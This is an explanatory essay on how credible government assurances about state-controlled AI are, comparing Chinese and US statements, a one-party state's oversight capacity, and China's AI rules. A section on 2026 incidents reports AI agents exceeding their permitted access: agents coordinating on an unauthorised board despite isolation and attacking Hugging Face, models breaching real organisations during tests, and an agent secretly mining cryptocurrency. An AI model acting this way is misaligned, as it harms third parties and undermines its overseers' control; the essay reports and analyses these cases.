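# Assurances that state-controlled AI will be managed responsibly or used only for defence

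## What do governments promise about AI, and when is a promise credible?

Several governments build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) or steer the companies that build it, and they tell the world in speeches, position papers and joint declarations that they will do so responsibly. Other countries have good reason to care whether these statements are true. Armed forces already use AI, and many researchers expect more capable systems to make biological, chemical and cyber attacks easier, or to escape their operators' control. But foreigners can rarely inspect the laboratories and military commands where this work is done, so they have to decide how much to trust what a government says.

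State-controlled AI is AI that a government builds, owns or can direct, including the systems of private firms that cannot refuse the government's orders. It can be hard to tell whether a firm has the power to refuse, as the United States shows. In May 2026 its Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A company can in principle decline such a contract or attach conditions. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tried to attach conditions in February 2026, when it insisted that the department not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes the dispute that followed. If a firm can hold to its conditions against the government's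 wishes, its models are not state-controlled. A firm has far less room to try this in a one-party state, where no court, press or opposition can overrule the ruling party.

An assurance is a government's statement, binding or not, about how it will develop or use AI. Governments give three kinds, which are easy to confuse.

- **Careful development.** The government will assess risks, test systems and train the people who use them. The evidence for this lies in procedures and records.
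- **Human control.** People will remain in charge of what AI systems do. This can mean that a soldier is able to call off a weapon. It can also mean that developers will prevent loss of control, a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop it.
- **Defensive use.** The government will use AI to protect itself and will not attack or dominate others with it. This assurance concerns purpose, and an inspector who examined the software might learn little about that.

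A government can keep a promise to manage AI responsibly while breaking a promise to use it only for defence. An army could test a targeting system thoroughly, keep an officer in command of it at all times, and still use it to invade a neighbour.

### The official statements

CNA's *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021) identifies a December 2021 document as China's first position paper on regulating military AI. China submitted the document, *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021), to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty forum on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. It contains three assurances. The ministry wrote that countries should develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", and that weapon systems "must be under human control", with efforts to let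 a person suspend them at any time. It also wrote that military AI "shall never be used as a tool to start a war or pursue hegemony".

Nearly all these sentences have "countries" as their subject. China calls on every state to behave this way, so the reader has to infer that China is making a promise about itself. The passage on defence also allows for "advanced weapon systems" and "legitimate defense capabilities". The ministry does not explain who decides what is legitimate or which side has started a war.

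Xi Jinping, China's president, announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) in October 2023, and China's ambassador then sent it to the UN Secretary-General, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). The Initiative, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, introduces its proposals with the words "we would like to suggest". It gives developers, which it calls "R&D entities", the duty to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". On military AI, the ministry asked all countries, especially major ones, for a "prudent and responsible attitude" and made no promise of purely defensive use. It was more specific about political abuses, stating that China opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or intervene in other countries' internal affairs. Outsiders could at least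 catch a government doing those things, although the document sets no consequence for them.

The Global AI Governance Action Plan came out on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai with strong official backing. Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) carries the full text. Its 13 proposals include shared platforms for safety testing, exchange of information about threats, and systems for tracing misuse, according to the *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) by Concordia AI, which follows AI safety in China. These measures could produce evidence of careful development if someone carried them out. Concordia AI pointed out that the conference, rather than the central government directly, had issued the plan, and that no government body had publicly committed to implementing it.

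A year later Xi addressed the same conference in person. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi 2026), he called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI "always under human control", and for measures "to forestall loss of control". He also said China was continuously improving its rules to make AI "safe, secure and controllable". In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum of specialists, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called the speech his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She added that "controllability" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and she did not think it clear that China's leaders share the worries of the international AI safety community.

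The same speech also contains promises that can be checked. Xi said that within five years China would offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes and seminars and enable 30 countries to use its AI weather-warning system. In 2031 anyone will be able to count the places and the countries. He gave no number, date or named system for human control.

At the White House on 24 September 2026, Xi Jinping said that China and the United States had "both the capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good" and to keep its development under human control, according to the Chinese account in Guangming Online's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). Donald Trump offered no matching assurance. He had written beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "our guardrail is the DOJ", meaning the Department of Justice,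 as the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026) reported. The summit did produce a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). These add to an earlier statement by the two countries on human control over nuclear weapons.

The main American text, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, is older. The United States launched it in February 2023, under President Joe Biden. Its ten measures include legal reviews, oversight by senior officials, rigorous testing, and the ability to switch off systems that show unintended behaviour. Unlike in the Chinese texts, the states that endorse it say they "will" implement the measures and release "appropriate information" about how they do so. They therefore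 promise, in their own name, careful development and human control, but they don't promise to use AI only for defence.

Steene and Jenks (2023) explain in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that the Declaration creates no new legal obligation. Shawn Steene helped to develop the Declaration at the Pentagon. Steene and Jenks also write that "auditable" in the Declaration means that a state's own defence personnel must be able to audit the methods and data behind a system. Nobody outside that state's defence establishment has a right to do so.

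The Declaration's current status is uncertain. It had 54 endorsing states in March 2024, when they held their first plenary meeting and planned three working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). More recently, the CFR's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* referred to training and support "previously done" under the Declaration. This may mean that the work has lapsed, but it is weak evidence and does not show that Washington has withdrawn. There is stronger evidence that the United States is reluctant to sign anything further. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a non-binding set of 20 principles, but the United States and China did not, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*.

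None of the six statements is legally binding. They differ in whom they cover and in how much an outsider can check.

| Statement | Whom it covers | Test of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese position paper on military AI, 2021 | "Countries", especially major ones | None |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | All countries; developers, on human control | None; suggests a future system of risk testing |
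| Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 | The international community | None in force; proposes shared testing |
| Xi at the World AI Conference, July 2026 | All countries, and in places China itself | None for control; numbers and a deadline for aid |
| Xi at the White House, September 2026 | China and the United States | None |
| US-led Political Declaration, 2023 | Armed forces of endorsing states | Ten measures, which each state audits for itself |

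In Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, the analyst Jin attributes China's refusal to join the Spanish text partly to doubts about vague phrases such as "responsible use". The complaint is fair, and it applies equally to the phrase "prudent and responsible" in China's own papers.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. A government that means to keep AI under human control will say so, but a government with other plans also has good reason to, because it gains goodwill and gives up nothing. In 2021 China signed up to non-binding UNESCO guidelines against social scoring and mass surveillance, and CNA reported at the time that nobody expected it to abolish its own surveillance programme. China could sign whether or not it intended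 to follow the guidelines, so its signature was not evidence of its intentions.

A promise that can't be enforced or verified can still be informative when the government making it and the one hearing it want the same thing. No government gains by losing control of its own AI, so an assurance that it wants to avoid this is easier to believe than an assurance that it will never use AI to attack, where it might gain a lot by lying. But a government that sincerely wants to keep control may not know how, and may still skip precautions to stay ahead of a rival.

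Official statements can also have effects at home. Samm Sacks of New America, writing in DigiChina, described speeches at the Shanghai conference as policy guidance that companies interpret and may profit from following. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected Xi's speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. If she is right, foreigners would learn more from those rules than from the wording of the speech.

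A costly signal is an act that is easier for a sincere party to take than for an insincere one. Paying for 5,000 training places reveals little about a government's intentions towards AI, because a government that planned to misuse AI could pay for them as easily as one that did not. Admitting foreign inspectors reveals more, because a government with nothing to hide gives up some secrecy and accepts some embarrassment, while one that is breaking its word risks exposure.

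A small calculation shows how large the gap can be. The numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured them. Suppose an observer gives even odds that a state will keep its word, and imagine 200 such states, 100 keepers and 100 breakers. If 95% of keepers and 90% of breakers would make the promise, the observer hears it from 95 keepers and 90 breakers. The chance that a state which has made the promise is a keeper is

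95 / (95 + 90) ≈ 51%.

The promise has moved the observer by about one percentage point. Now suppose that 80% of keepers and 20% of breakers would admit inspectors. Among the states that do so there are 80 keepers and 20 breakers, and the chance becomes

80 / (80 + 20) = 80%.

The result depends on the ratio between the two rates, which is 95 to 90, or barely above one, for the promise and four to one for the inspectors. It also depends on the observer's starting belief. An observer who at first gave the state only a 10% chance of keeping its word would still be at about 10% after the promise, and at about 31% after the inspectors arrived. The inspectors must also be able to find something, because if the state can choose which buildings they see, more breakers will risk letting them in. If 70% do, the observer who started at even odds ends at 53%, hardly higher than after the promise.

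Observers can learn more from a state's refusal to make a promise than from a promise. In the same example, only 5 keepers and 10 breakers decline to make the promise, so the chance that a silent state is a keeper falls to one in three. It would be rash to draw the same conclusion from the American and Chinese refusals in Spain, where 50 of the 85 countries present did not sign and delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some of them hesitate. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some were uncomfortable about endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text. That suggests governments expect specific wording to have drawbacks for them.

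### Promises that go stale

A government may mean a promise when it makes it but later find that keeping it is no longer in its interest. Other governments can foresee this, so they give even a sincere promise less weight from the start. This is known as the commitment problem. A state that lags in military AI gives up little by renouncing "absolute military advantage", a phrase from China's 2021 paper. It is harder to tell whether the state would renounce an advantage it already held, and even its leaders may not know.

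Rivalry between governments makes their promises about AI less credible. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters at the Spanish summit that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", The Straits Times reported. Each would prefer that all show restraint but fears being the only one to do so. A government in that position can make a promise sincerely and still break it because it has come to suspect that the others will break theirs.

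Government promises about AI are vulnerable in different ways under different political systems. In the United States, a new president can abandon what the last one endorsed. The country launched the Political Declaration under Biden but did not join the Spanish principles under Trump. A one-party state may keep a policy for longer because no election can replace its government, but if its leaders change their minds, nobody in the country can make them keep their promises.

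Verification, for example by inspectors, lets one party detect when another has broken an agreement, without having to take its word. This eases the commitment problem because it shortens the time in which a government can benefit from cheating. But the promise must be precise enough for the parties to tell when it has been broken. For "AI is always under human control", they would have to agree on which systems the promise covers, what a person must be able to stop, and how quickly.

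## Can a one-party state steer AI more safely?

A government that promises to keep AI under control also needs the power to do so. Some people think China's one-party system helps, because no court or opposition party will block the state's orders to AI companies. According to Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025), Beijing has kept tight control while fostering innovation, which Western observers once expected such control to stifle. A state that can do both might be able to build powerful AI and still halt it when it becomes dangerous.

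Tomás B. (2025) raised a related question in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many people worry about AI escaping human control. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Tomás B., a citizen of neither country, asked why AGI would be worse under the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) than under the US government, and thought China's governing class was much more intelligent than America's.

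Commenters there and elsewhere have made parts of an argument for trusting a one-party state with AI. The strongest version rests on four claims: the state can order companies to stop; central control prevents a race between the country's own developers; rulers who fear losing power will also fear losing control of AI; and leaders who plan decades ahead can be patient.

### The power to stop a company

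In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the e-commerce company Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Ant Group, the payments and lending company he controlled, was preparing to raise about $34 billion in what would have been the largest share sale in history. On 3 November, two days before trading was to begin, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale. Ma largely disappeared from public life. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, the human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang (2026) calls this the most famous example of what happens to Chinese entrepreneurs who appear too independent.

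Over the next year regulators fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion for abusing its market power, ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing service Didi days after it listed in New York, and banned for-profit tutoring of schoolchildren in core subjects. American regulators work far more slowly. In the month of Ma's speech, the US Justice Department sued Google over its dominance of internet search, and the judge did not order remedies until September 2025.

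The Chinese state can quickly stop even its largest companies. It is less clear that it does so when the public is in danger. Regulators had good reason to worry about Ant, which arranged huge numbers of loans while partner banks carried most of the risk. Yet they stepped in only after Ma had insulted them, two days before the share sale was due to be completed. The rest of the campaign dealt with market power, data and the cost of schooling. By 2022 economic growth had slowed, and the leadership was promising to support the same technology companies.

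The state has since used this power on Manus, a company whose AI agent carries out tasks for a user with little supervision. Manus launched the agent in China in March 2025 and later moved its headquarters and most of its operations to Singapore. On 29 December 2025 Meta announced that it would buy the company, reportedly for about $2 billion. China opened an investigation in January 2026. In March it barred two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving the country, according to a Financial Times report cited in *China blocks Meta’s acquisition of Chinese-founded AI startup Manus* (Liu, 2026).

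On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top planning agency, prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and told the parties to undo it. The one-sentence announcement, in Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), gives no reason beyond "laws and regulations". In *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026), Beijing lawyer Kenneth Zhou says this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign purchase in China's AI sector under security rules that took effect in 2021.

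Meta had already completed the deal and built Manus's technology into its own products. A person briefed on the decision told the Financial Times that a finished deal was hard to unwind and that the order served mainly as a warning to others, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. But in September Manus announced that it had resumed independent operations, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*. The Chinese state had forced one of the world's richest companies to give up a business based in another country, and the travel ban on the founders probably helped.

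But Beijing did not claim that Manus's agent was dangerous. Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) attributed the order to concern about the transfer of advanced technology, and Liu described a fear of losing key technology to the United States. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, defended the decision and insisted that it did not stop AI companies from going abroad. On any of these accounts, China used its power to keep AI capability for itself, which is no evidence that it would use the same power to give up a capability because it was unsafe.

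An order to stop also has to come in time. Several leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. If such a model proved dangerous, Beijing could punish the developer and block the files in China, but it could not recall the copies people had already made.

### Racing at home and abroad

When companies compete to release the best model, each has a reason to cut its testing short, because it may lose customers to a rival that releases sooner. A government can remove that reason by requiring them all to complete the same checks before release. It could also merge the rival projects into one. A democratic legislature could do this too, but companies would lobby against the law and challenge it in court, and a one-party state can avoid most of that.

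China has not merged its AI developers, and the state is less of a single actor than the argument assumes. *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh) points out that much of the responsibility for AI falls on local governments, whose interests and abilities differ. *Techno-Federalism* (Wu, 2025) likewise describes local governments as pivotal in carrying out AI policies and experimenting with them. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) rejects the idea of top-down command and describes officials working more flexibly with private companies.

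Adam Bartley's *China's AI Development Trajectory* (2025) traces how China's local governments came to compete over AI. The national AI plan of 2017 called on them to "forcefully develop new AI industries" and to build industrial parks for them. Local officials took this as permission to compete with one another within limits set by Beijing. In July 2025 Xi Jinping publicly criticised their "reckless investment" in strategic industries, which he said led to duplication and waste. His criticism suggests that central control had not ended domestic rivalry.

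Bartley also offers some support for the other side. Since about 2022, he writes, Beijing has tightened its control over the technologies it considers vital, including AI and advanced chips, and local governments have less freedom to set their own policies. But he says Beijing centralised to compete better with the United States. China's leaders had concluded that the looser approach was not meeting their goals, and American export bans had cut off technology that Chinese companies relied on.

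A single national project would have no domestic rivals and might use the time it gained for testing. It might equally use every chip and engineer to catch up with the Americans. Central control can end a race among a country's own developers, but the government would still need an agreement with the other side to end the race between countries.

### Rulers who fear losing power

MattJ, a commenter in the LessWrong thread, suggested that autocratic states might restrict the most advanced AI more than democracies would. Autocrats usually fear any opposition, and a very capable AI could become an adversary itself or strengthen one. On this argument, even rulers who are neither kind nor honest would keep AI under control, for the same reason they control generals and billionaires.

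This reasoning works best for loss of control, which no government wants. For other dangers, measures that protect the regime may do little to protect the public. A ruler wants AI that obeys him and won't help his opponents. The public also needs AI that won't help a criminal make a pathogen or break into a hospital's computers. Wang argues that ideological control and regime security are central to what Beijing means by "AI safety". She notes that Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and that tests of the main Chinese language models have found systematic limits on discussing subjects such as Tiananmen, Taiwan and Xi.

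A model can comply with state censorship and still fail other safety tests. R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, avoided politically sensitive subjects but blocked none of the harmful requests in a test by the American company Cisco, according to figures that commenters quoted in the thread. Two American models did little better, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B failing to block 96% and OpenAI's GPT-4o 86%. A commenter who looked at the breakdown found all three equally bad on chemical and biological questions. The models are old, and the test is weak evidence of which country's AI is safer today. But R1's developers had evidently controlled what it said about politics without making it refuse much else.

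Rulers and the public also have different interests after an accident. People nearby need to hear about it at once, while a government that claims to be competent and in control may prefer that they never do. A ruler who fears unrest or a stronger foreign rival more than he fears AI also has a reason to use it in the police and the army before anyone has tested it properly.

### Long plans

An American president serves a four-year term, and the largest AI companies answer to investors who watch their results every quarter. China's leaders face no such deadlines and publish plans that run for a decade or more. In principle, they can accept slower progress now for a better outcome later. Beijing has done something similar with chips by discouraging Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H200, an American AI chip, even after Washington permitted its sale. The policy holds back Chinese developers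 today but is meant to build up a domestic chip industry.

A government can be patient in pursuit of any goal, however, and China's plans put growth and technological leadership first. The 2017 plan aims to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Bartley quotes the plan's ambition of a "first-mover advantage", which requires China to get there before other countries. In 2025, according to Wang, Xi urged the government to mobilise national resources to speed up the use of AI across the economy. The policy on Nvidia chips also fits this pattern, because it aims to make China self-reliant.

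The officials who carry out the plans have shorter horizons than the planners. Xi accused local officials of chasing ambitious projects to win promotion and then avoiding responsibility when the projects failed. Even central priorities can fall far short of their targets. China set out to meet 70% of its own demand for semiconductors by 2025, but Bartley reports an estimate of 30% for 2024, with investment about $1 trillion below what the goal required. A long-term plan for AI safety would depend on the same officials. It would also be harder to supervise, because the central government can count chips but has no comparable measure of how carefully a laboratory tests its models.

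### Whose AI would be worse?

Commenters in the LessWrong debate disagreed partly because they were imagining different futures. Tomás B. had asked them to assume that AI would serve the interests of the country that built it. On that assumption, a user named sammyboiz preferred that China build it, arguing that American workers' wages had stagnated while the very rich grew richer, and that a communist government would be more likely to share the wealth AI created. Jackson Wagner replied that Xi opposes what he calls "welfarism" and has been reluctant to support consumers directly in a downturn. Wagner also thought the United States had a better chance of changing course because its voters can replace their leaders.

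Other commenters questioned whether AI would serve any government. Wagner's first question was whether a country's laboratories could produce an AI that did what its makers intended. In April 2025 he saw far less work on that problem in China, and he asked whether anyone at a Chinese laboratory had resigned over safety, as several people at OpenAI had. Mitchell Porter replied by citing a 2024 Concordia AI report showing that Chinese discussion of AI risk did sometimes extend to human extinction, though it was much less prominent than in the United States. Porter was nearly indifferent to the larger question because he thought the differences between human political systems would shrink to almost nothing if AI became powerful enough.

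Rafael Harth also did not prefer the American case, because he thought preventing a disaster would probably take drastic action and he had less faith in the US government to take it. He called this view very uncertain. A commenter who was neither American nor Chinese expected both governments to seize control of AI projects as the technology matured, and so considered the character of the current leaders more important than the values of the two peoples. This commenter still slightly favoured America, but without much hope.

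These opinions come from an English-language forum whose members mostly write from outside China, and the votes on their comments are not evidence about either country. The thread is useful because it separates how fairly a country would distribute the benefits of AI from how well it would control the technology. A reader could agree with sammyboiz that China would distribute the benefits more fairly and still think it more likely to lose control of AI before there were any benefits to distribute.

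Erich Grunewald made the argument most relevant to loss of control. He expected the world to hear less about near-misses and reckless decisions if the CCP directed the work, because it censors and controls the media. He added that voters, courts, journalists and non-profit organisations in the United States can push a project towards more responsible choices. ProgramCrafter objected that the top laboratories publish little wherever they are, so the two countries were "equally opaque". Grunewald also pointed out that the more realistic choice is usually between a China six to twelve months behind the United States and one three to six months behind, rather than between AI in America and AI in China.

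### A quiet debate

The Chinese public appears calmer about AI than the American public. In a KPMG survey of 47 countries, which Wang cites, 69% of Chinese respondents said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. Wang attributes this calm to state control rather than public consent.

Wang shows that people in China who object risk censorship or police questioning. In 2019 Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, criticised facial recognition in the city's subway. When she later warned about mass surveillance and a national online ID system, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account, and state media attacked her. Censors have removed articles that urged the government to allow foreign AI tools or warned that AI would lower the quality of creative work. At a Halloween parade in Shanghai in 2023, police questioned a man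 dressed as a surveillance camera. Wang adds that since 2012 the government has crushed the independent organisations that might have turned private complaints into public pressure.

The Chinese government does permit some criticism of AI. Wang describes open discussion of scams and lost jobs, and a court ruling, widely discussed in China, that a company could not lawfully dismiss an employee on the grounds that AI had taken over his work. The government also restricts products it considers harmful, such as chatbots designed to make users emotionally dependent, but it decides which concerns to respond to.

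None of this shows how many Chinese people would oppose AI if they could speak freely. A majority might welcome it, especially if they find it cheap and useful. But the survey cannot show that they have considered the objections, because censors have kept some from them. For safety, the number of critics matters less than what they know. A professor who understands surveillance law or an engineer who has seen a model misbehave may have information that the government needs. If such people learn to keep quiet, the government loses that information.

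### How bad news gets lost

Every large organisation has this problem to some degree. The people who first notice that something is wrong usually need to tell a superior, who may get the blame and so has a reason to play it down. Suppose that a warning must pass through four officials and that each has an 80% chance of sending it on. The chance that it reaches the top is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 41%.

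If a journalist or an independent inspector also has an even chance of discovering the problem without going through the officials, the chance that the leaders hear of it by one route or the other rises to about 70%. The numbers are invented, and in reality the two routes would not be fully independent, but the example shows why a single outsider can be worth more than a modest improvement in each official's honesty. A one-party state tends to make officials less likely to report problems, because it punishes people who bring bad news, and it also removes many of the outsiders.

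This problem contributed to the Soviet Union's disaster at Chernobyl, where a reactor exploded during a safety test on 26 April 1986. Because of a serious design flaw, the control rods meant to shut the reactor down could, under some conditions, briefly increase its power when they first entered the core. Soviet engineers had measured this effect in 1983 at a plant of the same type in Lithuania. The designers knew about the flaw but did not correct it in time, and the operators at Chernobyl did not understand the danger when they pressed the emergency button.

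After the explosion, the plant's managers passed on radiation readings that were far too low, partly because the instruments they relied on could not register anything higher. The authorities waited about 36 hours before evacuating the nearby town of Pripyat. They told the public nothing until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a nuclear plant in Sweden had detected the fallout. The 1 May parade in Kyiv, about 100 kilometres from the reactor, went ahead.

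China's response to COVID-19 began in a similar way. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned fellow doctors in a private chat group about patients with an illness that resembled SARS, a deadly disease that had spread from China in 2002 and 2003. Four days later the police made him sign a reprimand for spreading false statements. The city's health commission then announced no new cases for much of the first half of January, while local politicians held their annual meetings. On 20 January a government expert confirmed on television that the disease was spreading between people. Li caught the disease and died in February.

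After SARS, the Chinese government built a national computer system so that hospitals could report dangerous infections straight to Beijing, bypassing local officials who might hide them. The technology worked, but doctors in Wuhan still answered to local officials who did not want news of the coronavirus outbreak to get out. The New York Times reported in March 2020 that hospitals there deferred to those officials and held back from using the system as intended.

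A system for reporting dangerous behaviour in AI models could fail in the same way. The first person to notice the behaviour would probably be an engineer whose employer wanted to release the model and whose local government wanted the company to succeed.

### Command that worked and a democracy that failed

Once the Chinese government accepted that there was an epidemic, it acted more forcefully than most democracies could. On 23 January 2020 it sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people. It built two hospitals there in under two weeks and sent tens of thousands of medical workers to the region. By late March the city was reporting hardly any new infections. China recorded fewer than 5,000 deaths from COVID-19 up to the end of 2021, while the United States recorded more than 800,000. The Chinese figure is probably too low, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

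This is strong evidence that central command can protect people from a danger that the leaders recognise and want to defeat. Everyone in the government knew the goal and could track progress by case numbers. The same government then struggled to change course. It kept up its lockdowns through 2022, although a more contagious variant had made them increasingly hard to sustain. That December, after protests in several cities, it abruptly dropped them while many older people still lacked enough vaccine doses. Estimates of the deaths that followed range from several hundred thousand to about two million.

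Bad news can also fail to reach decision-makers in democracies. On 27 January 1986, three months before Chernobyl, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle, advised against launching Challenger the next morning. Freezing weather was forecast, and they feared that the rubber seals in the rockets would stiffen and leak. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. The officials who made the final decision never heard about the dispute. A seal failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

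NASA and the Soviet nuclear industry had a similar failing before their accidents but behaved very differently afterwards. Within two weeks of the Challenger launch, The New York Times had published internal NASA warnings about the seals. A presidential commission questioned the engineers in public and reported in June 1986, and NASA did not fly another shuttle until September 1988. In August 1986, Soviet delegates gave an international meeting a detailed account of Chernobyl that put most of the blame on the operators. An international group of nuclear safety experts did not revise its findings to give the reactor's design its full share of the blame until 1992, after the Soviet Union had ceased to exist.

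Openness did not permanently fix NASA's safety problems. In 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and investigators found that managers had again grown used to a known defect and dismissed engineers' concerns. A free press and public inquiries make a country more likely to learn the cause of a disaster, but they can't ensure that an organisation keeps applying the lesson.

### What the public learned about AI incidents

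In the summer of 2026 American AI companies had serious accidents of their own, and the public learned a good deal about them. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, was attacked between 11 and 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that the attackers were probably its own AI agents, whose hacking skills it had been testing.

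OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company paused part of its training work for two weeks. A US senator later opened an inquiry.

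Anthropic also disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests its staff had set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

The companies were not especially open. Hugging Face, the victim, told the public about the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The public heard about Anthropic's faulty tests more than three months after they began in April. Nobody outside the companies can be sure that they have disclosed everything. Still, the news came out through a victim, the developers themselves and an outside investigator, so ProgramCrafter's phrase "equally opaque" does not fit the events of that summer.

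No Chinese laboratory appears to have published a comparable account for the same months. Earlier incidents came to light more haphazardly. In October 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for sabotaging an AI model's training, but only after the story had spread on Chinese social media. In January 2025 Wiz, an American security company, discovered that DeepSeek had left a database of users' chats open to anyone on the internet.

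Chinese researchers themselves reported the most relevant case. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper from a team linked to Alibaba, describes a coding agent called ROME. When the company's firewall raised an alarm about the team's training servers, the researchers traced the activity to the agent. Without being told to, it had opened a connection to an outside computer and used Alibaba's chips to mine cryptocurrency. The researchers deserve credit for publishing this. The case also shows that AI systems built in Chinese laboratories can behave in the kind of way that alarmed the Americans.

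The lack of public reports of Chinese AI agents breaking out of tests could have innocent explanations. Chinese models have generally trailed the best American ones, and a less capable agent is less likely to break out of a test. Chinese companies may run fewer experiments of this kind. They may also have reported incidents to the authorities, who chose not to publish them. Or the companies may not have looked closely enough to notice any.

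How much an observer should read into silence depends on how likely an incident would have been to come out. Imagine two countries, and suppose that in each there is an even chance that a laboratory had a serious incident over the summer. In the more open country 80% of such incidents become public, and in the more closed one 10%. These numbers, too, are only illustrative. If no news comes from the open country, the chance that an incident happened there and stayed hidden is

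(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%.

For the closed country it is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47%.

Silence from the open country is reassuring because it lowers the observer's estimate from 50% to 17%, while silence from the closed country barely changes it. The same reasoning applies to companies, so an American developer that reports nothing and lets in no outside investigators has not shown that its systems are safe.

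## What do China's AI rules require, and are they enforced?

Chinese AI companies publish little about their accidents but must tell regulators a lot about their products. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees online censorship. TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, writes the technical details of the rules, including tests with pass marks.

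China's government has regulated one AI technology at a time since 2022. The newer rules supplement the older ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), so several sets of rules apply to a single chatbot.

| Step | Main instrument | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Rules on recommendation algorithms; rules on "deep synthesis" | March 2022; January 2023 |
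| Security assessment and registration | Generative AI measures; TC260 standard | August 2023; November 2025 |
| Labels on AI content | Labelling measures and a national standard | September 2025 |
| Complaints | Generative AI measures; TC260 standard | August 2023; November 2025 |
| Penalties | Cybersecurity Law, as amended, and other laws | January 2026 |
| Extra duties for AI companions | Measures on human-like interaction | July 2026 |

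### Before launch

A Chinese company that has trained its own language model and wants to offer it to the public as a general chatbot must first file its algorithm with the CAC. This duty applies to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", in the translation by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023). The phrase has no clear boundary, but it almost certainly covers a chatbot open to everyone. The company describes the algorithm and its purpose and submits its own risk assessment, and the CAC publishes a short summary. The deep-synthesis rules, which cover software that generates or alters text, images, sound or video, also require the company to verify its users' identities.

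The company then needs a second approval, through the CAC's provincial office. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call the arrangement "dual filing". Here, "registration" refers only to this second step. The application includes a security assessment, the company's rules for the people who labelled its training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

The tests are in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a standard that TC260 drafted with help from companies including Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek. The standard is formally only recommended, but it supports the registration process, so a company that wants approval has good reason to meet it. The company must first sample each source of training data and reject any in which more than 5% of the material is "illegal and unhealthy". Human checkers later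 examine at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be clean.

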